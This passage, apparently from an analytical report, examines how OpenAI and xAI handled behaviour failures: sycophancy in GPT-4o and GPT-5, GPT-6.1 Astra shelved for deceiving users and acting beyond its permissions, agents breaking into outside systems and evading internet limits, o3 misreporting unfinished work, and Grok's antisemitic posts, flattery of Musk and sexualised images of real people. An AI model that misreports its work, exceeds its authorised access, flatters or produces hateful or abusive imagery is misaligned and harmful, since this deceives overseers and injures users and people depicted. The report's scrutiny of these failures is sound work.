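| GPT-5, model that reasons before answering | 0.040 | 72% lower |

OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers from an early A/B test. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The company called these measurements preliminary.

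These results are good, and they come from a change to training, so this was more than a patch. The comparison also shows that much of the flattery remained after the rollback. The test used a recent version of GPT-4o, available months after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, and that version still scored nearly three times as high as its replacement.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, then reported sycophancy scores as evidence that the training worked. If the same kind of grader produced both, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. A model could stop calling every idea brilliant and still quietly agree with users when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's brief had warned about such skilful flattery, which is harder to detect than the April version. The A/B sample came from real conversations, which helps, but a grader that misses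 subtle flattery would miss it there too. Settling the question would require tests by outsiders using other methods.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that GPT-5's fast model was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy, and that the sycophancy "still isn't great".

### Testing after GPT-5

That autumn, OpenAI extended its tests to one of the subjects it had left out of its release process in April. On October 3, 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in answers that fell short of the company's standards. For this launch, OpenAI created new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance, and compared the updated model with the August 15 version.

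OpenAI tested later models for other faults in more realistic ways. Before releasing GPT-5.5, for example, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in a sample that resembled users' real conversations, with identifying details removed. A similar method could also catch flattery that specially written questions miss, but a model that rarely produces forbidden content can still flatter users.

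It is harder to tell whether OpenAI still gives sycophancy as much attention as it did in August 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on health and alignment (how well a model does what people want) have headings for mental health and for deceiving users, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it under another heading, such as mental health, where simulated users put pressure on the model and agreeing with a delusion would presumably count as a failure. Still, a separate sycophancy score published with every model would make it much easier to see whether the problem was coming back.

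OpenAI's record on its smaller promises is mixed. It gave ChatGPT users a choice of preset personalities when it released GPT-5. With its October 2025 update to a model already in use, it showed the openness it had promised by publishing figures from before and after the change. But it published them on October 27, more than three weeks after people had started using the new version, and one well-documented update doesn't prove that OpenAI now announces all the subtle ones.

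OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", which would make the promise hard to break, and whether the company has run one is unconfirmed. The alpha phase was meant to find out what interested users thought of a model before everyone else got it, whereas OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns about hacking.

Changing the Model Spec alone would have made little difference, since it already prohibited sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's more useful promise was to test whether its models followed the document. It did this for the rule against sycophancy, using a score in GPT-5's training, and tested separately for deception. No one can judge whether long-term satisfaction now counts for more until OpenAI explains how it measures it.

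### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT's menu at once. The backlash came very quickly, according to Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Some people found GPT-4o more personable and human, and called GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protest was arguably a much stronger form of thumbs-up feedback. OpenAI had trained a model to flatter people less, some users disliked it, and the company brought back the model that flattered them more. Adam Newgas wrote in an online comment that OpenAI could learn either that sycophancy is terrifying or that much of a model's popularity depends on it.

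Newgas also thought that much of the trouble came from a botched launch, which left users with lower limits and, in his view, stupider models. Users also had reason to be angry because GPT-4o, which some had used every day for a year, disappeared without warning. The protest shows that reducing flattery may anger users, because they judge a model's whole personality and can't easily separate its kindness from its agreement with them. It doesn't show that they wanted flattery itself, since a model can be warm without being dishonest.

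GPT-5 remained the default after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, and people who wanted the older model had to select it. But OpenAI was now knowingly offering a model that scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the one it recommended, and the people most attached to GPT-4o were probably the most likely to choose it. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Did behavior become a reason to block a launch?

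OpenAI's most important promise was to hold back a model over its behavior, even if users liked it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company does this, because they usually don't hear about the models it holds back.

The release of GPT-5 was an early sign that a bad test result would not automatically block a launch. The fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, but OpenAI released it and said it would follow up with improvements. Its researchers had read the sexual answers and judged them low in severity, and the hate speech result was similar to that of another model already in use. These were reasonable arguments, but they show that the decision to launch still depends on how people at OpenAI weigh the results.

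The clearest case of a blocked launch came more than a year later, on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, where it often presents new products.

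Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal, whose article appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects:

1. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
2. It had problems with what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

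The model was also better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between these strengths and the model's faults. A model that stops to ask about everything gets too little done to be useful, but one that pushes through every obstacle may do things nobody has allowed.

In some ways this is what OpenAI had promised in 2025. It had listed deception among the behaviors that could block a launch, and it gave up a more capable model shortly before an event where it could have shown the model off. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and this time the company heeded them. GPT-5's system card also shows that OpenAI was measuring deception by August 2025, well before the problems of 2026.

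Those troubles are still the likelier reason for the decision. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further cases, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing websites. A week before cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions.

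The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra closely resemble the behavior in these incidents. An agent that tries to use outside services without permission might break into one, and if it also misreports what it did, the company will take longer to find out. Flattery causes a different kind of harm and had little to do with the decision.

OpenAI also changed its rules because of the incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened what it calls its "alignment training and thresholds". It also introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass before its own staff can use them. This goes further than the 2025 promise, which concerned public releases, and it makes sense because many of the agent incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release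 of GPT-6 Astra had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

No one at OpenAI has given the same explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told The Wall Street Journal that Astra was a separate case from the models whose training it had paused. The link to GPT-4o is therefore an inference from the timing, the type of fault and the stricter thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also presented the earlier pause as fulfilling an older commitment. He wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That commitment concerns dangerous abilities, and he did not mention the lessons of GPT-4o.

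OpenAI's treatment of an earlier model supports the inference. In a test of coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave deceptive answers 47% of the time. It sometimes claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done. OpenAI kept o3 in ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, three months after promising to treat deception as seriously as other safety risks. The comparison is imperfect because o3 was already on sale and the promise covered new launches. GPT-5's reasoning model, a new launch, cut the rate to 17%. But before the agent incidents, OpenAI was evidently willing to offer a model that often misreported its work.

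There is no publicly known case of OpenAI holding back a model because its staff found it too flattering, despite users loving it in trials. Such a case would be a better test of the promise.

OpenAI planned to keep the base model that GPT-6.1 Astra was built on, find out what had gone wrong, and use reward signals to encourage better behavior, much as it had with sycophancy in GPT-5. On November 17, 2026, fifty days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's reasons for holding back the earlier version, including how the model "communicates back to the user" about its work.

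GPT-6.2 Astra still had some of that weakness. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception", and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is investigating the cause.

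OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later, it released another that was also less open about its work than Astra, though the second model's fault may have been much milder, and OpenAI did not report the same trouble with permissions. Jain gave no threshold when she explained the cancellation, so outsiders cannot tell how much dishonesty would stop the next launch.

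## What did xAI change after Grok's antisemitic posts?

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised three safeguards. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X. This time xAI blamed old instructions that an update had restored. The safeguards had not stopped them. xAI fixed these faults, and two more in Grok 4 that month, mainly by changing Grok's instructions. It later trained Grok to be more honest, but in November 2025 Grok repeated a claim popular with Holocaust deniers and lavishly praised Musk. By June 2026, xAI had gone about six months without updating the prompts it had promised to publish.

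### Three promises in May

Grok has its own app and website, and it also replies on X when users tag "@grok" in a post. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the X version so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then inserted claims about violence against white South Africans into unrelated replies. The idea that they face a genocide is a conspiracy theory long popular on the far right. xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

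This was the second such incident in three months. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

xAI did not name the person responsible in May or disclose how they had changed Grok. Grok itself told users that its prompt contained an order to treat the genocide as real. But as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out, Grok is an unreliable source on this, because language models often make things up.

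The company promised to:

1. add checks so that employees could not change Grok's prompt without a review;
2. set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch what automated systems missed;
3. publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok" (IT-Online).

xAI already had a review process, and whoever made the change had got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The first promise would therefore help only if the new checks were harder to avoid. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person got such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

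That same week, Grok told a user it was sceptical that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the May 14 change had also caused this reply. If it hadn't, restoring the old prompt would not have prevented a similar reply.

### The posts of July 8

xAI changed Grok's instructions again that summer, this time on purpose. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it gave an answer about political violence that he disliked. According to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*, he complained that Grok was too "woke" and announced that xAI would retrain it. On July 4 he wrote that xAI had improved it "significantly".

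Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that holiday weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. The May prompt had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. According to Fortune (2025), the new version told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Testers soon noticed that Grok sometimes answered in the first person as if it were Musk.

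On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in an old video game. In some cases, users had not asked for such content.

xAI made several changes that day. It began deleting the posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. It also stopped Grok from writing text replies on X, as *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* (2025) describes. Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This could have meant a classifier that checked Grok's replies, but it could also have meant another instruction in the prompt.

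The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming its users. xAI apologised late on July 11 and gave a different explanation.

### How old instructions could make Grok repeat hatred

*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reprints xAI's full statement. According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when the company updated some of the code that runs before a request reaches Grok on X. The update accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, and Grok ran with them for about 16 hours. xAI said the model itself had not changed and its other products were unaffected.

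To find out which instructions had caused the trouble, xAI ran what researchers call ablations. An engineer removes one part of a system, such as a line of the prompt, and checks whether the bad behavior stops. xAI blamed three lines, which told Grok to:

- tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
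- answer like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reply that matches the tone of a thread about football is usually fine. The trouble comes from combining the lines with the posts that Grok reads. In the invented case of the Belgian drivers, it could happen like this:

1. Someone on X insults Belgian drivers, and others join in with cruder insults.
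2. A user tags Grok and asks for its opinion.
3. The software puts the instructions, the thread and the question together into one text and sends it to the model.
4. The model is supposed to match the tone of the thread, and the tone is abusive. It is also supposed to add something new and not worry about causing offence, so a dry answer with accident figures fits the instructions badly.
5. Grok posts a fresh insult. This is now part of the thread, so the model may read it the next time someone tags Grok there.

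The model is the same at every step. It would have given the accident figures the day before, because its input then contained no instruction to match the insults. xAI described a similar effect, in which Grok reinforced any leanings users had already drawn out of it in a thread, including hate speech.

Microsoft found that Bing's model also sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Bing's model had no known instruction to do this, whereas xAI had explicitly told Grok to do so in its old prompt. Grok's replies were public, as Tay's had been, so each bad one could reach a large audience without anyone taking a screenshot.

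Willison (2025) relays an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt for Grok's posts because a small prompt change can't push other models into racism and Nazism. That claim is too strong, since users got Copilot to play a tyrant who demanded worship. But those users wrote a prompt for that purpose, while xAI's instructions asked only for bluntness and a matching tone. A model firmly trained against hate speech should have refused to match the tone of an antisemitic thread.

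xAI may well be right that the update triggered the posts, but the model's training probably made them easier to trigger. Czopek also concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had likely played a role. Within days, Musk wrote that the trouble came from the foundation model.

### What the published prompts don't explain

Many people blamed the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's published prompt, and xAI seemed to agree when it deleted the line on July 8. A few days later, xAI blamed a different sentence, about not being afraid to offend. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

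The explanation may be innocent. xAI only started publishing its prompts in May, so it may have stopped using the sentence before then and left a copy in its code. Another of the old instructions, not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", supports this because it closely resembles the May prompt. But xAI could also have used the sentence after May without publishing it, and the public history doesn't show which happened.

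The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. The line permitting politically incorrect claims was in Grok's published prompt by July 6, but the worst posts came on July 8, after the update that xAI blamed. Grok 4, released that week, had a similar line in its prompt, but its best-known faults were different. This suggests that the published line alone was not enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

Grok was already making antisemitic claims on July 6, when it told users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood. The update that accidentally restored the old instructions came the following night, so it can't have caused those replies. xAI's statement covered only the 16 hours after that update. Most likely, the deliberate change made Grok more willing to make antisemitic claims, and the accidental one made its replies much worse.

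xAI did not abandon the aim behind the deliberate change. The New York Times tested Grok with different versions of its prompt, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By July 11, three days after the Hitler posts, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On subjects such as abortion and discrimination, it still leaned left. The Times took this as a sign that Musk can control Grok only up to a point through its prompts.

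Still, the tests show that a single sentence can greatly change Grok's answers. After the July 6 change, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Companies usually test a new model for weeks before they release it. Edits like this one need testing too, because xAI could change Grok's politics over a weekend by editing a text file.

### Why the May promises didn't help

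xAI's promise to review prompt changes was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own. In July, the instructions reached Grok through a change to code. Someone who reviewed only the prompt file would have seen nothing wrong. To catch the fault, xAI needed to compare the complete text that Grok received with the text it had approved, which a computer can do automatically before every release.

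The monitoring team should have had a better chance of catching the posts. The update went live at 11 p.m. in California, already morning in Europe. xAI said it observed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. Even if it noticed them just before noon, it left Grok running for more than three hours. A team working around the clock could have caught the posts overnight and paused Grok before looking for the cause.

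Publishing the prompts could not have exposed the old instructions, because xAI updated the GitHub page by hand and never posted those instructions there. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it took effect. That would help only if xAI published the whole text sent to the model, including anything added by other code.

xAI also described tests that it runs before it changes Grok on X. It first tests a new model by itself, then connects it to X and tests the whole system, including the prompt, with the kinds of people who use the site. Plenty of people on X post abuse, so a test like this should have revealed the fault quickly. xAI did not explain whether the July 7 update went through these tests. The process it described begins with a new model, and a change to code alone may have skipped it.

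xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganised the code that had added them. It recreated the threads that had triggered the antisemitic posts and checked that Grok no longer responded the same way. It also said it had added "pre-release processes" and more tools for seeing what the system was doing.

The new testing processes could be the most valuable changes xAI made that month. If xAI reruns the recreated threads before every update, for example, it will catch the same fault if it returns, even from a different cause. But xAI did not describe the processes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it still uses them. It also did not promise that a failed test would stop a release.

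### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 soon caused two more embarrassments. It gave its surname as one it had found in a meme about the earlier posts, and it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

Grok's prompt contained no instruction to look up Elon Musk's views. For contentious subjects, it specified sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". The Decoder reported that Grok looked up Musk's views only when a question called for a political or social judgement, not when someone asked about the best kind of mango. Simon Willison thought Grok most likely did this because it had information that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI.

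xAI's explanation on July 15 was similar. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and tried to agree with them. This is a reasonable inference for an employee who has to speak for a company. It is a bad one for a chatbot that is supposed to give its own assessment of the evidence.

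Willison (2025) found the changes in xAI's published prompts. One new line said that Grok's "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told Grok to trust its own knowledge about its identity and avoid searching for that information. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second line, probably because people could otherwise tell Grok to search.

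The second line was also a small overcorrection. With it, xAI told Grok to distrust everything other people had written about its behavior, including accurate news reports. If a user asked Grok to explain what had happened on July 8, Grok had instructions not to look it up.

Both repairs were stopgaps, because the model could still reach the same conclusion from information about who owned the company. The new line only instructed it not to act on that conclusion, and only in products that used this prompt. xAI seems to have understood this, since it said a fix to the model itself was coming.

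By then, xAI had explained and repaired four failures of Grok in about six months:

| Date in 2025 | Failure | Cause given by xAI | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee's change to the prompt | Removed the instruction |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Restored the earlier prompt |
| July 8 | Praised Hitler and attacked Jews | Old instructions that a code update added to the prompt | Deleted the instructions and reorganised the code |
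| Mid-July | Searched for its surname and for Musk's views | The model's reasoning and the results of its searches | Added instructions to the prompt |

The fixes all removed or added instructions, which was a sensible place to start for the first three because xAI had traced the fault to an instruction. But each fix responded to one particular piece of text. The common factor in the failures was that xAI could release a new prompt to everyone on X without first testing its effects.

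### A model card and a risk framework

Musk also promised to retrain Grok, which would be a much more fundamental change than any of these edits. In July he wrote that xAI would select the data for its next foundation model far more carefully, instead of training on the whole internet. If xAI removed antisemitic text from that data, the model would have less of it to imitate. But Musk had announced the retraining in June because he found Grok too "woke", and selecting data to fix that could make the model worse in other ways.

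Outsiders have little evidence of what xAI did. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which covers Grok 3, scored the company 0 on disclosing how it acquires training data. Without a description of the old data, it would be hard to tell whether the new data was different.

xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card (other companies call theirs system cards). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was easy to check. He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

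xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20, about six weeks after the launch. It reports how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests, whether it would carry out malicious tasks with several steps, and how easily commands hidden in its tools could hijack it. For some of the tests, xAI put its rules on refusing requests into the system prompt. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described protection at three levels. xAI had trained that model on examples of correct refusals, it placed a reminder of the rules before every request from other companies' software, and it filtered what users sent.

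These measures protect against people who ask for something dangerous. The July posts were a different problem, because many of the people who tagged Grok had not asked it for anything forbidden. A model that refuses every request for help with a bomb can still post antisemitic replies when a thread turns antisemitic.

xAI (2025) published a risk management framework on the same day as the Grok 4 card. It covers malicious use and loss of control over AI, and sets numerical limits for both. One limit uses MASK, a set of questions designed to pressure a model into lying. A question might cast the model as a zoo's marketing assistant and ask about something that would put visitors off. The test compares this answer with the one the model gives when nothing in the prompt encourages lying.

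xAI's rule for releasing a model was:

dishonesty rate on MASK < 1/2

A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. xAI's other limit was stricter, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls both limits nearly meaningless and points out that xAI did not disclose whether it had met the second one. The criticism of the MASK limit seems fair, because a limit that permits so much lying would rarely stop a release.

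Neither limit covers Grok's praise of Hitler in July, which was not a lie as MASK defines one or an answer to a forbidden request. The framework would have been a poor safeguard against those posts even if both thresholds had been much stricter.

xAI has revised the framework since, largely to meet legal requirements. xAI (2025) wrote the December version to comply with a new California law on transparency in AI. The version of June 2026 follows part of the European Union's code of practice and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks, according to xAI (2026). These requirements apply to other large AI companies too, so xAI would probably have written something similar if Grok had behaved perfectly.

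The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F overall. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had seven experts grade nine companies. The index criticised xAI for having no procedure that links breaches of its limits to release decisions. xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so it may have procedures that the experts could not see.

### November 2025

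xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on November 17. xAI reported that it had trained the model to be honest and that this made it lie less on MASK. It had also measured the model's sycophancy.

That same week, Grok told people on X that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other exaggerated compliments. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning users had worded their questions to get such answers. Some certainly had, after seeing how funny the results were. But a chatbot is easy to manipulate if asking for a comparison is enough to make it rank its owner above a professional athlete, and xAI had known since July that Grok gave Musk's views special weight.

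The line xAI added on July 15 told Grok not to take its opinions from Musk. It did not address Grok's flattery of Musk, since a model can follow that instruction and still overrate him. A sycophancy test could also miss the problem, because such tests usually check whether a model flatters the person it is talking to, and Grok was flattering its owner to other people.

That month, Grok also wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a claim Holocaust deniers have made for decades. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

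This was at least the third time in seven months that Grok had posted something false or hateful about Jews or the Holocaust. The instructions that xAI blamed in July can't explain the French post, because xAI said it had deleted them four months earlier. Removing those three sentences from the prompt therefore had not dealt with every cause. Only systematic tests can measure how often Grok makes such claims.

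The July posts continued to hurt xAI. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed antisemitic content among Grok's harmful outputs when she questioned the Pentagon about using the chatbot.

### Penalties during training

xAI went further in the spring of 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company explains that it now penalises harmful tendencies while it trains the model. Another language model judges how serious the bad behavior in an answer is, and xAI lowers the answer's reward accordingly. xAI applies such penalties in exercises designed to bring out the bad behavior, and also more generally across several kinds of training.

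This is similar to what OpenAI did about flattery in GPT-5, and it has the same weakness, because the model learns to avoid only what the judge detects. But it changes the model itself, so the effect should carry over to every product that uses it.

The card's examples of harmful behavior are deception, sabotage, sycophancy and overconfidence, not hate speech. xAI could use the same method to train Grok not to join in an antisemitic thread, but the card's description of the method does not show that it did.

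xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, kept some of the tests for later models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists tests for honesty, sycophancy and "epistemic bias". The epistemic bias test presumably checks whether Grok favours some views or sources regardless of the evidence, which would make it the most relevant to Grok's problems in 2025. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists behavior tests for honesty and sycophancy but not epistemic bias. The company may have moved that test or stopped reporting it.

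xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, but by the summer of 2026 it had published a card for each of these models. The change is a lasting one. Marks and others had criticized the missing report and called for this change, and the July posts made their criticism harder to ignore, but the new laws also put pressure on xAI to publish.

### Are Grok's prompts still public?

xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts at all. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* noted in May 2025 that many people doubted the story of a rogue employee, but it praised the decision to publish. In November, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on the web and on X, and for several other features. xAI even published the text it places before requests from other companies' software. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no prompts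 for their leading models, and neither did the three Chinese companies in the comparison.

Because Grok's prompts were public, reporters could find the line about politically incorrect claims within days, and Willison could show that the sentence xAI blamed was missing from the public record. ChatGPT's prompt was not public, so when OpenAI changed it in April 2025 to reduce the chatbot's flattery, outsiders had to rely on leaks or the company's own description to learn what had changed.

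However, xAI never published Grok's prompts completely. In late August 2025, it apparently added instructions against misuse and published them only later. Such delays matter because a prompt can cause harm within a day, as the July instructions did in the 16 hours they were in use.

xAI had promised that the public could review every change to Grok's prompts, but it stopped updating the published prompts around December 2025. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last change as six months old. Future of Life Institute also dated the last update to December 2025. xAI very likely changed some of its prompts after that, because it released Grok 4.20 and went through the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

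The lapse makes the earlier repairs harder to judge, because outsiders cannot easily check whether Grok still has the instruction to form its own opinions, or whether xAI removed it because a newer model no longer needed it. xAI has not published a specification of how Grok should behave, comparable to OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so the prompts had been the best public evidence of what the company wanted from its chatbot. In April 2026, when Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes its chat prompts, the newest Grok prompt on GitHub was about four months old.

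## What did xAI change after Grok undressed people in photographs?

Shortly before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit any picture on X with Grok, and users soon had it undress real people, including children. On January 9, 2026, xAI began letting only paying subscribers make pictures with Grok on X. On January 14, only days after governments had started to act, X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such pictures more broadly in countries where they are illegal. In the following months, journalists still got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. Britain's investigation was still open in October and the EU's in December, when an EU ban on AI systems that make such pictures began to apply.

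### The pictures

Complaints began after xAI added an image-editing button, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Users could choose a picture on X and tell Grok in a few words how to change it. Some had it remove people's clothes partly or completely. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that others had it put children in sexualised positions or show them being hurt.

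xAI could blame Grok's earlier antisemitic posts on faulty instructions. When Grok undressed people in photographs, it did what users asked, and the feature worked as designed. The people harmed were often not using Grok, and a woman who had never opened the chatbot could find an altered picture of herself under her own post.

AI Forensics, one of two research groups that estimated the scale, started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% as 18 or younger. The study also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them political.

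Minimal attire can include ordinary beachwear, so some of the pictures in the 53% may not be abusive. A model that guesses ages will also mistake some people just under 18 for adults and some just over 18 for minors. The sample leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's own app.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, instead estimated the total number of sexualised images Grok made within weeks. Eunews (2026) gives the group's figures as 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 of children, while Vergnolle puts the number of children's images at 23,000 or more. Either figure for children is less than 1% of the total, a smaller share than AI Forensics found, but the two groups counted different things.

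xAI had put little in the way. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which the team responsible for preventing Grok's most serious harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia's attorney general later criticised the published system prompt, as an Associated Press story in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* describes. It told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor.

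An instruction like that can keep the model from being too cautious, since adults often call other adults girls. But in a tool that edits photographs of strangers, it tells the model to ignore one of the few warning signs it has. xAI may have removed the instruction since, but the gap in its published prompts makes that hard to check.

### A warning, then a paywall

In early January, X's Safety account first warned users that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning did not change Grok. It may have deterred some people, but X could punish users only after they had made the pictures. It also covered only illegal content, and in some countries a degrading picture of an adult may be legal.

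On January 5, the European Commission condemned the images. The same day, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and demanded an explanation by January 9. That week, the Commission also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports.

xAI introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline. It covered pictures made through Grok's account on X. It presumably reduced their number, and it meant that X had payment details for the people who could still make them. But subscribers could make the same pictures as before, and the separate Grok app still made pictures for people who paid nothing. Virginia argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". This may be too harsh, because a smaller number of abusive pictures is still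 an improvement. Without figures from xAI, though, nobody outside can tell how much the number fell.

xAI had an obvious alternative. The editing button was about two weeks old, so the company could have removed it and returned Grok to the way it had worked before Christmas. Google had switched off Gemini's pictures of people over images that were far less harmful.

### The blocks of January 14

Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans on Grok. On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X, and California began a similar inquiry soon afterwards. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have a site blocked in Britain (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

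On January 14, X announced two restrictions:

- Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. This applied to everyone, including subscribers.
- In countries where such pictures are illegal, X would also stop users from generating new images of real people in revealing clothing. Restricting a feature by the user's location is called geoblocking.

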